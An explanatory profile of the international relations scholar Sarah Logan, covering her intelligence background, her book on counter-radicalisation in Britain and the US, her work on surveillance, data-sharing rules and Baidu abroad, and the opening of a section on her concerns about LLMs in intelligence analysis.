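# Sarah Logan: career and research on security, technology and the state

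## Who is Sarah Logan, and what posts has she held?

Sarah Logan is a scholar of international relations at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Before becoming an academic, she worked in intelligence analysis for the Australian government. She first researched counter-radicalisation in Britain and the United States, which is policy meant to stop people adopting violent extremist beliefs, mostly through persuasion, education and community work rather than force. She then studied how the internet and data affect the power of states. Most recently, she has written about artificial intelligence in national security, especially intelligence agencies' use of large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and generate text in response to requests.

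Another Sarah Logan, an economist and lawyer who works on energy and investment in Africa, is a visiting fellow in the Africa programme of the European Council on Foreign Relations.

### Government work

According to the Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Sydney, Logan held research jobs at the Australian Parliament and the Office of National Assessments, an intelligence agency, before her academic career. Her biography on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, describes her only as a former researcher in government. A speaker's biography for ANU's *Discussing AI, Automated Systems, and the Future of War Seminar Series* says she worked in intelligence analysis. The three accounts are consistent, since the Office of National Assessments mainly did analysis. None of them gives dates for either job.

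The Office was created on the recommendation of Robert Hope, a judge who led a royal commission on Australia's intelligence services from 1974 to 1977. He proposed an independent agency that would send assessments of political, strategic and economic issues directly to the prime minister. According to the Office of National Intelligence's *History*, the agency was established in 1977 and started work the following year. It was small, with 138 employees in 2015, and its director-general took no outside direction on the conclusions of its assessments. After a 2017 review of the intelligence agencies, the government replaced it in 2018 with the Office of National Intelligence, which does the same analytical work and has a wider mandate to lead the other agencies.

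Intelligence analysts judge what incomplete and partly secret information shows, so that governments can make decisions. Other people collect the information by intercepting calls, recruiting informants or writing embassy cables. The analyst then decides how far to trust each item, what the items show together, and how confident a minister should be in the result. Much of the material is not secret. The Australian Government's directory entry for the Office of National Intelligence lists reports from other intelligence agencies and from diplomats, information from the rest of government, and open sources such as news media and publications.

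In 2001, for example, Prime Minister John Howard publicly relied on an assessment by the Office of National Assessments to support the government's claims about asylum seekers at sea. The assessment later leaked and turned out to rest on press releases from the government's own ministers, so it repeated the claims rather than independently confirming them. Logan has no known connection with the case. An analyst who cannot trace information to its origin cannot tell whether two reports come from separate sources or the same one. The same problem arises in a new form when the material has passed through an LLM.

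Logan's time in government gives her some authority on how analysts handle sources, but much less on what agencies now do with AI, because she left well before LLMs came into general use.

### The doctorate, and what "political community" means

ANU awarded Logan a doctorate in international relations in 2014. Jacinta O'Hagan supervised her thesis, *Hold your friends close* (Logan, 2014), in which Logan asked why counter-radicalisation had emerged as a way of fighting terrorism in both the United States and the United Kingdom. She based her answer on the idea of political community.

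A political community is the body of people whom a state regards as belonging to it and owing it allegiance. It overlaps with citizenship, which in the narrow sense is a legal status that a passport is usually enough to prove. But belonging to a political community also involves looser expectations about loyalty and shared values, which no document records and about which people in the same country disagree. Someone may be a citizen in good legal standing and still deny that the state is what they owe allegiance to.

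Homegrown extremism, meaning violent extremism among a state's own citizens or residents and directed at that state, is the hardest case of this kind because the attacker is already a member. Ordinary tools for keeping out foreign enemies, such as border controls and visas, do little against a citizen. A government that wants to act before a crime has to take an interest in what its citizens believe, which is awkward for a liberal state. Logan treats counter-radicalisation as part of a continuing negotiation over who belongs and on what terms.

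The choice of concept also reflects Logan's aim of bringing counter-radicalisation into mainstream international relations theory, where, she argued, terrorism and counterterrorism had received too little theoretical attention. Most academic work on counter-radicalisation at the time came from Critical Terrorism Studies, a field that is sceptical of how states define and respond to terrorism. Her later work keeps the same orientation, examining how different technologies affect the state.

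The thesis itself is closed to readers until September 2027. Logan asked for the original embargo because she was turning the thesis into a book, and ANU later approved a longer restriction. Oxford University Press published the book in 2024 as *Hold Your Friends Close: Countering Radicalisation in Britain and America*. (Some lists date it to 2023.)

### From a law school back to ANU

Logan's next known post was a postdoctoral fellowship in the Faculty of Law at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. She was also a member of UNSW's Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation, a research centre. The fellowship ended by 2019, but her biographies do not give its start date.

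A law faculty is a slightly unusual place for an international relations scholar, but her interests had shifted by then. Her Lowy Institute biography, which dates from the fellowship, lists the internet's impact on international politics, online counterterrorism policy and the methods of computational social science, which uses computers to analyse large bodies of data about society. Online counterterrorism clearly links these interests to her thesis, because governments that worried about what citizens believed soon worried about what they read and watched online. That concern extends naturally to the data that security agencies gather and the rules for using it. From September 2018 to June 2019 she was a principal investigator on a project about such rules for big data in defence, national security and policing.

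In 2019 she joined ANU's Department of International Relations, where she had written her thesis. The department is part of the Coral Bell School of Asia Pacific Affairs.

### Humanising Machine Intelligence

At ANU, Logan also became a project lead in Humanising Machine Intelligence, a research initiative on the ethics and politics of AI. She probably held the role in her earlier years in the department, since an undated ANU profile that mentions it lists her as a Lecturer.

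The initiative began in 2019 under the philosopher Seth Lazar. ANU promised it more than $1.5 million a year for at least three years, a large sum for the humanities. Its stated purpose at the launch was to design AI that represents and promotes "Australian values", which leaves open whose values those are and who decides. A year later, in a call for doctoral students, ANU (2020) described the aim more carefully as data and AI systems that are "democratically, constitutionally, and culturally legitimate". By then the team had ten chief investigators from philosophy, computer science, political science, sociology and law, nine research fellows and three doctoral students.

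They divided the work into four themes:

- **Governance:** how states and technology companies exercise power through data and AI, and how to make that power just and legitimate. The team kept those two words apart. Power is just if its holders use it to do the right things, and legitimate only if it also responds properly to the will of the people under it.
- **Personalisation:** how platforms choose what each user sees, and what this does to attention, prices and public debate.
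- **Algorithmic ethics:** how to build moral considerations into systems that act without a human decision at each step.
- **Human-AI interaction:** how people's habits and biases alter the results once they start working with such systems, and how the systems change the people.

Logan's profile does not name the project she led. The governance theme is the closest match by subject, since it included a comparison of data protection rules in China, Australia and Europe, and she lists data rules across borders among her interests. The personalisation theme also relates to her older work, as team members studied how YouTube's recommendations can lead viewers towards more extreme political views. The initiative was still running in April 2023, when a speaker's biography from the University of Texas at Austin (2023) named the computer scientist Lexing Xie as its director.

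The initiative gave Logan a setting in which political scientists and computer scientists worked on the same problems. Her writing on AI is about institutions and information rather than the engineering of models. It starts from the premise, common to all four themes, that a technical system has to be judged together with the people and organisations around it.

### Present post

Logan's title varies between sources. ANU's research portal lists her as a "Research Fellow/Lecturer". AVERT, an Australian network of researchers on violent extremism, lists her as a Lecturer, but its entry repeats the portal's text almost word for word, so it isn't independent evidence. Neither entry is dated. The biography for her October 2024 seminar lists her as a Senior Lecturer, as does the one ANU published for her March 2026 seminar.

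The later, dated biographies deserve more weight. Senior lecturer is the rank above lecturer in Australian universities, so ANU probably promoted her before October 2024 without updating the portal. As of March 2026, then, she was a Senior Lecturer in the Department of International Relations.

### Current projects and recent work

In October 2024 Logan was working on two projects, one on the relationship between information and political authority and the other on how large technology companies affect states' capacity to control political violence.

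Both go back to old questions in political theory. Since Max Weber, scholars have commonly defined the state by its successful claim to a monopoly on legitimate violence within its territory. To enforce that claim, a state has to know who is planning an attack, who is talking to whom and where the money is going. Private companies, many of them foreign, now hold much of this information, so a government with police and courts may still depend on a company's cooperation to get it. Information also affects authority more broadly, because a government that no longer knows more than private firms do has lost one of its traditional advantages over them.

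The March 2026 biography has a list of research interests in place of the two projects:

- the future of open source intelligence, which draws on publicly available material
- the governance of international data transfers
- the development of global privacy norms
- the geopolitics of technology standards, the shared technical rules that let equipment and software from different makers work together

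Logan's funders have included the Annenberg School for Communication, the Australian Government, and a joint programme of a United Nations commission for Asia and the Pacific and an association of Pacific Rim universities. Her interest in open sources is close to the work of her former employer, the Office of National Assessments, which had its own centre for collecting and analysing open-source material.

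Most of Logan's recent public work on AI belongs to a project on AI and the resort to force, meaning a state's decision about whether and when to go to war rather than how it fights. The Australian Department of Defence funds the project, and the political theorist Toni Erskine leads it. Erskine (2025), in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, lists Logan among its researchers. The two had worked together before, on a conversation about new technologies, responsibility and luck in a 2019 book. A project seminar on 15 October 2024 covered Logan's warning about LLMs in intelligence analysis, according to a flyer from ANU (2024).

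On 11 March 2026 she turned to the question of who is accountable for a decision to go to war if AI has helped to make it. The abstract is in ANU's *Certainty and algorithmic accountability in the decision to go to war* (2026). Logan argues that democracies hold leaders to account partly through the minutes and memoranda officials write, which later generations can read. The Truman Presidential Library, for example, holds more than 500 documents on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. AI leaves no comparable record of how it produced its output. An LLM can write a memorandum explaining its advice, but the memorandum is only useful as a record if the explanation matches what the system actually did. Logan thinks that people who call for accountable AI are trying to use documents to remove uncertainty, and that there are other ways to hold someone responsible.

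Her example is the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the United Nations court that tried crimes from the wars of the 1990s. Its judges could not observe past events directly or count on states to hand over their files. They admitted new kinds of evidence, including forensic DNA and digital satellite images, although as laypeople they could not check how either technology worked. But they could ask whether other evidence corroborated a result, let the opposing side contest it, and establish that it was authentic. This allowed them to reach verdicts without complete certainty.

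The comparison is a useful reminder that people can be held responsible even when the machine is not fully transparent. But the tribunal worked after the event and had years to hear both sides. A cabinet deciding whether to respond to an attack may have only hours and no opposing counsel. Logan's approach seems much better suited to assigning responsibility for a war afterwards than to catching bad advice before it begins.

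## What does "Hold Your Friends Close" argue about counter-radicalisation?

Governments usually fight terrorism with coercive measures such as wider police powers, longer prison sentences, no-fly lists and, after 2001, the secret transfer of suspects to other countries for interrogation. But several have also paid for debate training, sports competitions, citizenship classes and information campaigns. Logan begins *Hold Your Friends Close* by asking why a state would offer such programmes if homegrown extremists want to kill their fellow citizens.

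Logan argues that counter-radicalisation programmes are about allegiance. In her view, homegrown extremists are loyal to a political or religious community that is not a state, and governments use these programmes to win back their loyalty to the state they live in.

### How the argument works

In her thesis, Logan says the British and American governments saw homegrown extremism inspired by al-Qaeda as something new. Irish republicans had bombed Britain for decades, but they wanted to move Northern Ireland from one state to another. Al-Qaeda's followers denied that a secular institution such as the state should be the basis of political life. Logan calls their ideas "anti-systemic", meaning roughly that they oppose the whole system of states.

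An attacker who already belongs to the political community is also denying that the state has any claim on its own citizens. Logan calls this the symbolic violence of the threat, and argues that governments took up counter-radicalisation in response to it.

Officials who believe that ideas and values drive the violence have a reason to try persuasion. The political scientist David Malet, who endorsed the book, describes the aim as getting people at risk to accept a story in which they belong to the nation. This aim helps explain the use of a football league, which is meant to draw young men into ordinary life in the hope that they will then find it harder to reject the country.

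The last step of the argument explains why countries differ. A government that asks for allegiance has to say what the allegiance is to, and countries have different ideas about that.

Logan's argument is about how the threat was perceived, so it doesn't depend on whether the threat was new. Anarchists in the 1890s also crossed borders and rejected states, but that doesn't refute the argument. Islamic State is a harder case because from 2014 it claimed to be a state, with territory, courts and taxes. Its recruits were therefore not simply giving their loyalty to a stateless community. But they had still turned against their home states, so the problem of allegiance remained.

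### From thesis to book

The thesis covered only Britain and the United States. The book adds a survey of policies around the world, which allows Logan to ask why states in general choose soft methods. It then gives Britain and the United States three chapters each, on the country's idea of political community, its legislation and its counter-radicalisation policy.

The thesis's finding about citizenship is more critical than the book's opening puzzle suggests. Logan found that counter-radicalisation in both countries showed a considerable narrowing of the informal side of citizenship, which concerns ideas and values. A person's legal status could stay the same while the state became more particular about what a good citizen believes.

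Oxford University Press published *Hold Your Friends Close* at the end of 2022. Texas A&M University's library dates the electronic edition to that year, and the Australian bookseller Readings gives 14 December 2022 for the hardback. WorldCat, a catalogue that libraries share, and AVERT's *Dr Sarah Logan* both give 2023 for the print edition, probably because publishers often put the next year's date on books that come out so late in the year. The 2024 date that also circulates is too late.

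### Britain: Prevent

Prevent is the British government's counter-radicalisation programme. Officials drafted it in 2003 as one of four strands of a counter-terrorism strategy, but it had little money or public profile until 7 July 2005, when four men living in England bombed London's transport network, killing 52 people. In *Grasping at thin air*, a chapter on terrorist propaganda online, Logan (2016) treats the programme as a response to those bombings and calls it ground-breaking and controversial.

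The early programme worked mainly through local councils. For 2007–08 the government gave a total of £6 million to about 70 councils in areas with sizeable Muslim populations. They spent it on youth projects, sport, training for imams and citizenship lessons in mosque schools. *Deepening Divides?*, a chapter on how Prevent worked in practice, criticises the initial focus on Muslims alone. This focus treated Muslims as one distinct community, while the government's own "community cohesion" policies were supposed to bring people of different backgrounds together.

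Channel, which began as a pilot in 2007, is the part of Prevent that deals with individuals. A teacher, doctor or police officer refers someone who seems to be moving towards terrorism, and a local panel decides whether to offer support. The support is voluntary and can include mentoring, counselling, or help with housing and work.

In 2011 the government rewrote the programme. It separated Prevent from general integration work, extended it to every kind of terrorism, including far-right terrorism, and defined extremism as vocal or active opposition to "fundamental British values", including democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty and tolerance of different faiths. Parliament went further with the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015, which requires schools, universities, hospitals, prisons and councils to consider in their ordinary work how to keep people from being drawn into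 terrorism.

The 2011 definition fits Logan's argument well because a person can meet it without supporting violence. It depends on the person's attitude to values that the government identifies with the nation. *Counter-Radicalization as Civic Integration* (2020) interprets the same history as a "civic turn" towards a narrow and restrictive idea of citizenship, which is close to what Logan found in her thesis six years earlier.

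The far right fits Logan's account less well. A white nationalist who attacks a mosque usually thinks he is defending the nation, so it would be odd to say that the state needs to win back his allegiance to the nation. He still disagrees with the government about political community, but the disagreement is over who belongs, which is a different dispute from the one with al-Qaeda's followers. Prevent's caseload has moved even further from the original threat. According to the Home Office, more than half of the people referred in the year to March 2025 had no identified ideology. Logan's account seems to explain why Britain started the programme much better than it explains what the programme has become.

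### The United States: Countering Violent Extremism

American policy came later and was a good deal thinner. The usual name for it is Countering Violent Extremism, or CVE. Logan dates its formal start to 2011, when the White House issued two documents, a short strategy in August and a longer *Strategic Implementation Plan* in December. The plan had three goals:

- more federal engagement with local communities and more support for them
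- better expertise on violent extremism in government and the police
- countering extremist propaganda "while promoting our ideals"

Much of the work consisted of meetings. Federal prosecutors and the civil rights office of the Department of Homeland Security held round tables with Muslim, Arab and Somali groups, who raised hate crime and treatment at airports as well as terrorist recruitment. In 2014 the Justice Department picked Boston, Los Angeles and Minneapolis for pilot programmes. The Obama administration then hosted a summit on CVE in February 2015, after the jihadist attacks in Paris and the rise of Islamic State (Jones and Smith, *The Strategy of Savagery*, 2015). Congress later provided $10 million for grants to local projects. The federal government never created a national referral scheme like Channel or placed a legal duty on teachers or doctors.

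Both governments also tried to answer propaganda directly, and Logan's 2016 chapter covers the policies and the bureaucratic reorganisation that followed. She follows the researchers Briggs and Feve in defining counter-narratives as material that tries to discredit and demystify extremist messages through ideology, logic, fact or humour.

Prevent and the 2015 duty were still in force in Britain at the start of 2026. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security cut its prevention office's staff and grants during 2025. That autumn, President Trump issued a memorandum telling Cabinet leaders to investigate political violence (*4th Quarter Newsletter*, 2025). Federal policy has therefore moved from the community work of the Obama years towards investigation.

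### Why the two countries differ

Britain adopted an official list of national values and imposed a duty on public servants, while the United States mostly held meetings and gave out grants. Logan attributes this contrast to the two countries' different ideas about citizenship and national belonging.

Her chapter titles give some sense of the contrast. The chapter on political community in Britain is "For Queen and Country", and its American counterpart is "To Form a More Perfect Union", a phrase from the opening of the Constitution. Britons traditionally owed allegiance to the Crown, and no single founding text sets out what they have in common. On Logan's general argument, a British government that wanted people to commit to shared values unsurprisingly had to write them down first. Americans already had the Constitution, which new citizens swear to support, and their schoolchildren pledge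 allegiance to the republic. But the Constitution also protects people who preach extreme opinions and bars the government from taking sides in religion. So American officials could promote civic participation and rights, but would have found it much harder to name beliefs that a good American must not hold.

Other scholars describe a similar split in different terms. Neumann (2013) separates cognitive radicalisation, which ends in extreme beliefs, from behavioural radicalisation, which ends in extreme acts, and describes a "European" and an "Anglo-Saxon" way of countering them. Britain's approach differs somewhat from America's, despite the "Anglo-Saxon" label. Ou (2016), in *Hearts and Minds*, compares the two countries and associates the North American method with behaviour and the European one with belief. That matches the measures above but does not yet explain them.

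The First Amendment, which protects speech and religion, might explain the differences between British and American policy without any theory of citizenship, because it would make an American version of the "British values" test very hard to defend in court. Logan could reply that the First Amendment is itself part of what Americans think citizenship means. I don't think the two explanations can be fully separated, but they predict different things about what officials wanted.

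The legal explanation would be stronger if internal papers showed that American officials asked for a programme like Prevent and government lawyers turned them down, while Logan's explanation would be stronger if nobody asked for one.

There is also an economic explanation. Quinlan's *Blurred Boundaries* compares how authorities in London and New York worked with Muslim communities between 2001 and 2014, and sets both in the context of neoliberalism, a style of government that relies on markets and hands public tasks to private and voluntary groups. This helps explain why governments worked through community partners, but Logan's account better explains why those partners were teaching citizenship.

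### What a policy history can show

Logan uses comparative policy history, tracing laws, programmes and the political arguments around them in Britain and the United States. The two countries suit this method quite well because both are liberal democracies that faced a similar threat in the same decade. The method can establish what came first and how governments justified what they did.

"Hold Your Friends Close" is weaker on causes. The two countries differ in their ideas of citizenship, but also in their constitutions, their police and the history of their Muslim populations, and two cases can't show which of these differences explain their policies. Shanaah and Heath-Kelly (2022) instead surveyed experts to build an index of how far 38 Western countries had implemented such policies. They then used regression to test whether implementation was related to the threat of terrorism, the size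 of Muslim minorities and neoliberal governance. This method can compare explanations across many countries, but it reduces each country's policy to a score and loses most of the detail about what officials thought they were doing. Logan's worldwide survey partly makes up for her focus on two countries by showing that the soft approach extends well beyond them.

Explaining why governments adopted these policies does not show whether they work. Wolfowicz, Weisburd and Hasisi (2022) found few rigorous evaluations, although programmes had existed for nearly two decades, and concluded that it was still unknown whether they were effective. Evaluation is difficult partly because terrorist attacks are rare. Most people who enter a programme would never have attacked anyone, so a low number of attacks afterwards is weak evidence that the programme worked.

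Individual failures are easier to find. CERL's *First Do No Harm* (2022), a study of Prevent's lessons for America, describes Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP David Amess in 2021. Ali had been through Channel years earlier, and the people handling his case discharged him because they thought he no longer posed a significant threat. At his trial, he said he had faked his cooperation: "I just knew to nod my head and say 'yes'". One case can't show that Channel fails in general, but it does show a problem for any policy built on allegiance, because officials can't observe loyalty directly and a person who wants to be left alone has a reason to fake it.

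The policy may also damage the loyalty it is supposed to build. Logan calls her chapter on British counter-radicalisation "A Suspect Community", a term the sociologist Paddy Hillyard used in the 1990s for the treatment of Irish people under British anti-terrorism law. *The suspect citizen* (Bruchhaus and Abbas, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 people in London and Birmingham and argues that Prevent reinforces the image of Muslims as a suspect community. Eighteen interviews can't establish how common the experience is. Still, some people could understandably doubt official assurances that they belong if the same programme treats them as likely suspects.

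### Reception and a later European study

The book seems to have attracted no published reviews. The publisher's page carries endorsements by Malet, Frank Foley and Arie Perliger, all of whom have written on terrorism or political violence. Publishers gather endorsements to sell a book, so this praise is little evidence of how a critical reader would judge it. Foley does point out that Logan is trying to explain both why policies are broadly similar across countries and why they differ in detail.

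The publisher also calls the book the first detailed policy history of counter-radicalisation in the two countries. That may be true of the two together, but Martin had already written an in-depth history of Britain's Prevent policy in *Counter-radicalisation policy and the securing of British identity*. He drew on interviews with people central to Prevent's development, and he emphasises the state's new role of dealing with people's "vulnerability to radicalisation".

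Vulnerability is also central to the closest later comparison, Heath-Kelly and Shanaah's *The Politics of Preventing Violent Extremism* (2025). They interviewed practitioners in seven European countries about how governments identify "vulnerable" individuals and direct preventive help to them through welfare services. Like Logan, they trace policy to national political culture. In Heath-Kelly's summary, each country's understanding of civil society also produces a picture of its opposite, the extremist. They call this the "enemy in the mirror".

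The agreement carries some weight because the two studies used different methods and covered mostly different countries. But Logan describes the person targeted as a citizen whose loyalty has gone elsewhere, while Heath-Kelly and Shanaah describe someone whom local agencies judge to be at risk and try to remake. Both descriptions could be accurate at different levels, because ministers who defend a policy talk about the nation and its values, while a social worker handling a referral has to decide whether a particular teenager needs help.

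## What has Logan written about the internet, data and the state?

Counter-radicalisation gave governments a reason to learn what their citizens believed, and the internet seemed to offer a way to do so. In much of her later work, Logan asks whether collecting more data makes a state more powerful, and how far state power now depends on private companies.

### Mass surveillance

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing that the agency and its British counterpart were collecting communications data in bulk. In *The needle and the damage done* (2017), Logan criticises two images that became common in the debate that followed.

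The panopticon is a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. Its cells form a ring around a tower, from which a guard can look into any of them. The prisoners can't tell when he is looking, so they behave as if he always is. Michel Foucault later used the design as a model of modern power, and in the Snowden debate it came to stand for a state that sees everything.

According to Clarke (2015), in *Big Data and Law*, NSA director Keith Alexander popularised the haystack image in 2013. In this image, a terrorist plot is a needle, and an agency needs the whole haystack to find it.

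Both images rest on the assumption that a state gains knowledge, and therefore strength, by collecting more data. Logan disputes this using the political theorist Yaron Ezrahi's distinction between information and knowledge. Roughly, an agency that holds records has information, but it doesn't have knowledge until someone has worked out what the records mean.

She also draws on James Scott, who described how governments made their populations "legible", for example by giving people fixed surnames and drawing up land registers, which made it easier to tax and conscript them. Those records were useful because officials had chosen in advance what to record and had left out everything else. Bulk data leaves out much less, so an agency that holds it has to worry that the clue to the next attack is already somewhere in its files. Logan concludes that mass surveillance makes states anxious as well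 as powerful.

Clarke, a consultant and visiting professor at UNSW, was responding to a draft that Logan presented at a workshop there in December 2015. By his account, Logan pointed to the very low success rate of mass surveillance, asked whether anyone could usefully define the needle in the haystack, and raised the problem of false positives. To illustrate that problem with invented numbers, suppose that 500 people in a country of 50 million are planning attacks, and that a program classifies 99% of people correctly. It will flag 495 of the plotters and about 500,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged is a plotter.

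This is a strong objection to searching everyone's data for unknown plotters. It is weaker against another common use of bulk data, in which an analyst looks up who called a known suspect's phone number.

Other writers had similar ideas. *The signature of security* argues that the haystack image led the public to debate how big the haystack should be and how long agencies should keep it, and that few people asked whether collecting it produces knowledge at all. In The New Inquiry's *The Anxieties of Big Data*, Kate Crawford had described "surveillant anxiety", people's fear that their data reveals too much about them and may also misrepresent them. Logan's article is about the anxiety of the state that watches them.

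Clarke liked the comparison of the two images but not Logan's call for new metaphors to replace them. He thought metaphors help newcomers to a subject, but real progress needs models. He also complained that she had given too little attention to the hay. An analyst can't judge what an item of data is worth without knowing who created it, how and why. That seems a fair criticism of the draft, and Logan's next projects came closer to answering it.

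### Rules for sharing and using data

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments wanted their security agencies to share more information. Earlier research had blamed poor sharing on legal limits, rivalry and mistrust between agencies, and technology. *Rules in information sharing for security* (online 2020, print 2022), by Chan, Logan and Bennett Moses, treats rules as a system of trust. An official who hands over a file loses control of it and may never have met the recipient. If both work under the same rules, the official has some idea of what the recipient will do with it.

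The article adapts a framework from the criminologist Richard Ericson, who distinguished the contexts in which people follow rules, and applies it to an Australian case study. It finds that law, culture and technology interact to determine who gets access to information. A new statute may therefore change little if officials still interpret it cautiously, or if the database cannot grant the access that the law now allows. The article has 26 citations, the most of any recent work that ANU lists for Logan.

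The 2018–19 project on which she was a principal investigator, *Articulating law and policy principles for guiding Big Data usage*, asked what the rules should be. It was the last project in a five-year law and policy programme at the Data to Decisions Cooperative Research Centre, an Australian body that built big data tools for security agencies. Its report, by Bennett Moses, de Koker and Logan (2019), in *High Level Principles*, is for the people who write the laws and design the systems, rather than for analysts. Its principles include these:

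- Agencies should process personal information only where this is reasonably necessary for a defined and legitimate purpose, and should keep it no longer than they can justify.
- People should be able to predict how agencies will apply the rules, which excludes secret interpretations that depart from a law's plain meaning.
- If the data or the technique is unreliable, decisions about keeping or using the data should reflect that.
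- Human decision-makers should stay accountable for decisions that seriously harm someone, and need to understand where the data came from, what it means and how good it is.

The last of these is very close to what Clarke had asked for. Under the report, agencies can meet the requirement for opaque systems by testing their inputs and outputs. Logan similarly argued in 2026 that judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal could use DNA evidence without understanding the laboratory work.

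The report also says that any use of big data must be proportionate, and adapts a test from Australia's High Court. Under this test, a measure that limits a fundamental right must be necessary and rationally connected to a legitimate and sufficiently important objective. The importance of that objective must also be in adequate balance with the extent of the restriction.

The test of necessity is easier to pass than it sounds. A less intrusive alternative counts against a measure only if its effects would be identical. Collecting less data could always miss something important, so an agency can nearly always say that narrower collection would not have the same effect. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the final balancing, the part people are most likely to disagree about.

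Neither the Australian government nor the agencies adopted the principles. Bennett Moses and colleagues say they kept them general partly because it is easier to agree on general principles than on specific laws.

### Meta-power

Logan's work on surveillance is about the power a state has over people, but she has also written about power between states, in *The Meta-Power of Technology*, a 2018 chapter with the international relations scholar J. P. Singh. Meta-power, a concept from Singh's earlier work, is the capacity of networks and the interactions they carry to change actors' identities and interests and the institutions they belong to. Scholars often take those identities and interests for granted and think of power as the ability to make others do what you want.

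An armed drone, for example, gives a government more power of the ordinary kind. A social network that lets sympathisers in ten countries think of themselves as one movement creates a new actor, which is meta-power. The concept is useful for describing changes that counting weapons or computers would miss, but it is hard to test because technology is usually only one of many reasons identities change.

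The same book, which AVERT lists as edited by Caroline Kaltofen, Madeline Carr and Michele Acuto, also contains Logan's conversation with Toni Erskine on agency, responsibility and luck.

### Baidu in Vietnam and Thailand

*The Geopolitics of Tech* (2015) is Logan's most detailed study of a technology company. It covers Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, and the company's failure in Vietnam. She wrote it as a research fellow in digital politics at ANU, a post missing from her later biographies.

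The Chinese government holds internet companies liable for what their users post and discuss. A company that censors too little can lose its licence, so the large ones have censorship departments. Baidu cooperates because it earns most of its money in China. But it is a private company, listed on the NASDAQ in New York since 2005. Logan searched Chinese-language loan documents and Baidu's financial filings for state funding of its foreign expansion and found none. Baidu's head of international communications told her that the company was "cash-rich" and did not need state credit.

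Vietnam looked like a good market for Baidu because it had the largest online population in South East Asia and, like China, was a one-party communist state that filtered the web. One senior industry figure told Logan that regulators were keen on a company that might respect their rules more than Google or Facebook did. Baidu arrived in 2011 and began advertising a social network and a music player in mid-2012, but two years later it had largely withdrawn. It never launched its search engine in Vietnam, and its staff there reportedly never rose above twenty.

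To find out why, Logan interviewed people in Vietnam's technology industry, many of whom were worried about being identified. She also collected every report mentioning Baidu from eleven Vietnamese news outlets in 2012. Of the 23 reports, 18 were mainly about the company, and 15 of those were negative. All 15 appeared between late June and late August, as the social network launched and relations with China over the South China Sea worsened. The stories linked Baidu to Chinese censorship and to China's territorial claims. Logan judged that they made false claims about the company's practices and played on popular anger at China.

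She concludes that the company itself is "bordered", meaning that people abroad associate it with the Chinese state even where that state has given it no support.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the count of 15 stories suggests. The managing director of *Thanh Nien*, one of the newspapers, wrote all of its anti-Baidu articles and told Logan that other papers copied them. Several of the 15 may therefore be the same story.

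Press coverage also can't show why users stayed away. About 71% of Vietnam's internet users were already on Facebook, despite an unofficial ban, so any new social network would have struggled. Baidu had failed in Japan a few years earlier, largely for commercial reasons, by Logan's own account. Hostile coverage probably made a difficult launch worse, but it's unclear by how much.

Logan followed the Vietnam study with *Chinese tech abroad: Baidu in Thailand* (2018), a report written with B. Molloy and Graeme Smith for the Internet Policy Observatory, the University of Pennsylvania programme that had also funded the earlier study. Thailand is a useful comparison with Vietnam because it has no territorial dispute with China in the South China Sea.

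Baidu's Chinese identity has since been an advantage in Thailand. The Star's *Thailand taps Baidu to ease Chinese tourists’ safety worries* (2025) reported that the Thai tourism authority signed a letter of intent with a Baidu unit in February 2025. The authority wanted to reassure Chinese travellers after news of the alleged kidnapping of a Chinese actor. So a company's association with its home state can help or hurt it abroad, depending on what the other country wants.

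Also in 2018, Logan and Miranda Forsyth published a short article in the magazine *Human Rights Defender* on telecommunications and human rights in Papua New Guinea.

### Poverty data in Thailand

Logan returned to Thailand, and to the sharing of information inside governments, through AI for Social Good, the joint programme that had helped to fund her work. ESCAP, the UN's regional commission, and APRU, the universities' association, ran the programme with funding from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. According to ESCAP's *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, a first phase sponsored eight research projects between 2019 and 2021. The second phase worked directly with government agencies and, according to APRU's *The next stage* (2022), was due to run until the end of 2023. Logan was a principal investigator from April 2022 to July 2023.

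The second phase produced four papers, two for Thailand and two for Bangladesh. The Bangladeshi papers were about AI in maternal health and pregnancy monitoring, and the other Thai paper was about sharing health data. According to APRU, Erskine, the academic lead, worked out the research questions with the government partners, which in Thailand were a policy office for higher education and science and the national electronics research centre. The teams presented their results at ANU in July 2023.

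Logan (2023), in *Addressing Challenges in Data Sharing for TPMAP*, examined the Thai People Map and Analytics Platform, which uses big data and AI to target anti-poverty measures. The platform depends on departments sharing their records, so Logan asked how the Thai bureaucracy could do this better. Her talk at the summit was titled "Who's Rules?", according to APRU's *AI for Social Good Summit 2023 Program* (2023), and a researcher from the electronics centre responded to it.

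Her main finding, as APRU summarised it in a press release, was that the barriers were cultural rather than technical or legal. This is a sharper distinction than in her article with Chan and Bennett Moses, where law, culture and technology were hard to separate. In the same release, Logan herself mentioned problems with data integration, common standards, resources and directives from senior leaders, not all of which are obviously cultural.

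The problem has continued since the project ended. In December 2025 the World Bank (2025) still found separate systems and overlapping mandates across the Thai government, particularly in the social sector, and little use of AI. In July 2026 Thailand's Big Data Institute opened a consultation on what would be the country's first comprehensive data-sharing law, with a central platform for government and private data, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Launches Public Consultation on Draft Data-Sharing Law* (2026). The law would be a reasonable test of Logan's finding. If it passes and departments then start sharing data freely, the barrier was more legal than she thought.

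## Why does Logan warn about large language models in intelligence analysis?

In 2024 Logan warned that large language models (LLMs) would worsen two old weaknesses of intelligence analysis, with consequences that could extend to a decision to go to war. She had already argued that an agency can hold a great deal of data and still know very little. LLMs seemed to offer a way around this problem because they can process far more text than any team of analysts and answer questions in ordinary language.

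### How training text shapes the answers

A developer trains an LLM by having it predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large body of text. When a prediction is wrong, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The finished model answers a question by generating one likely word, or part of a word, after another. It doesn't keep the training documents in a form anyone can consult, so it usually can't show which of them led to a particular claim. Its answers tend to be better on subjects the training text covers well, but it can write just as fluently about other subjects.

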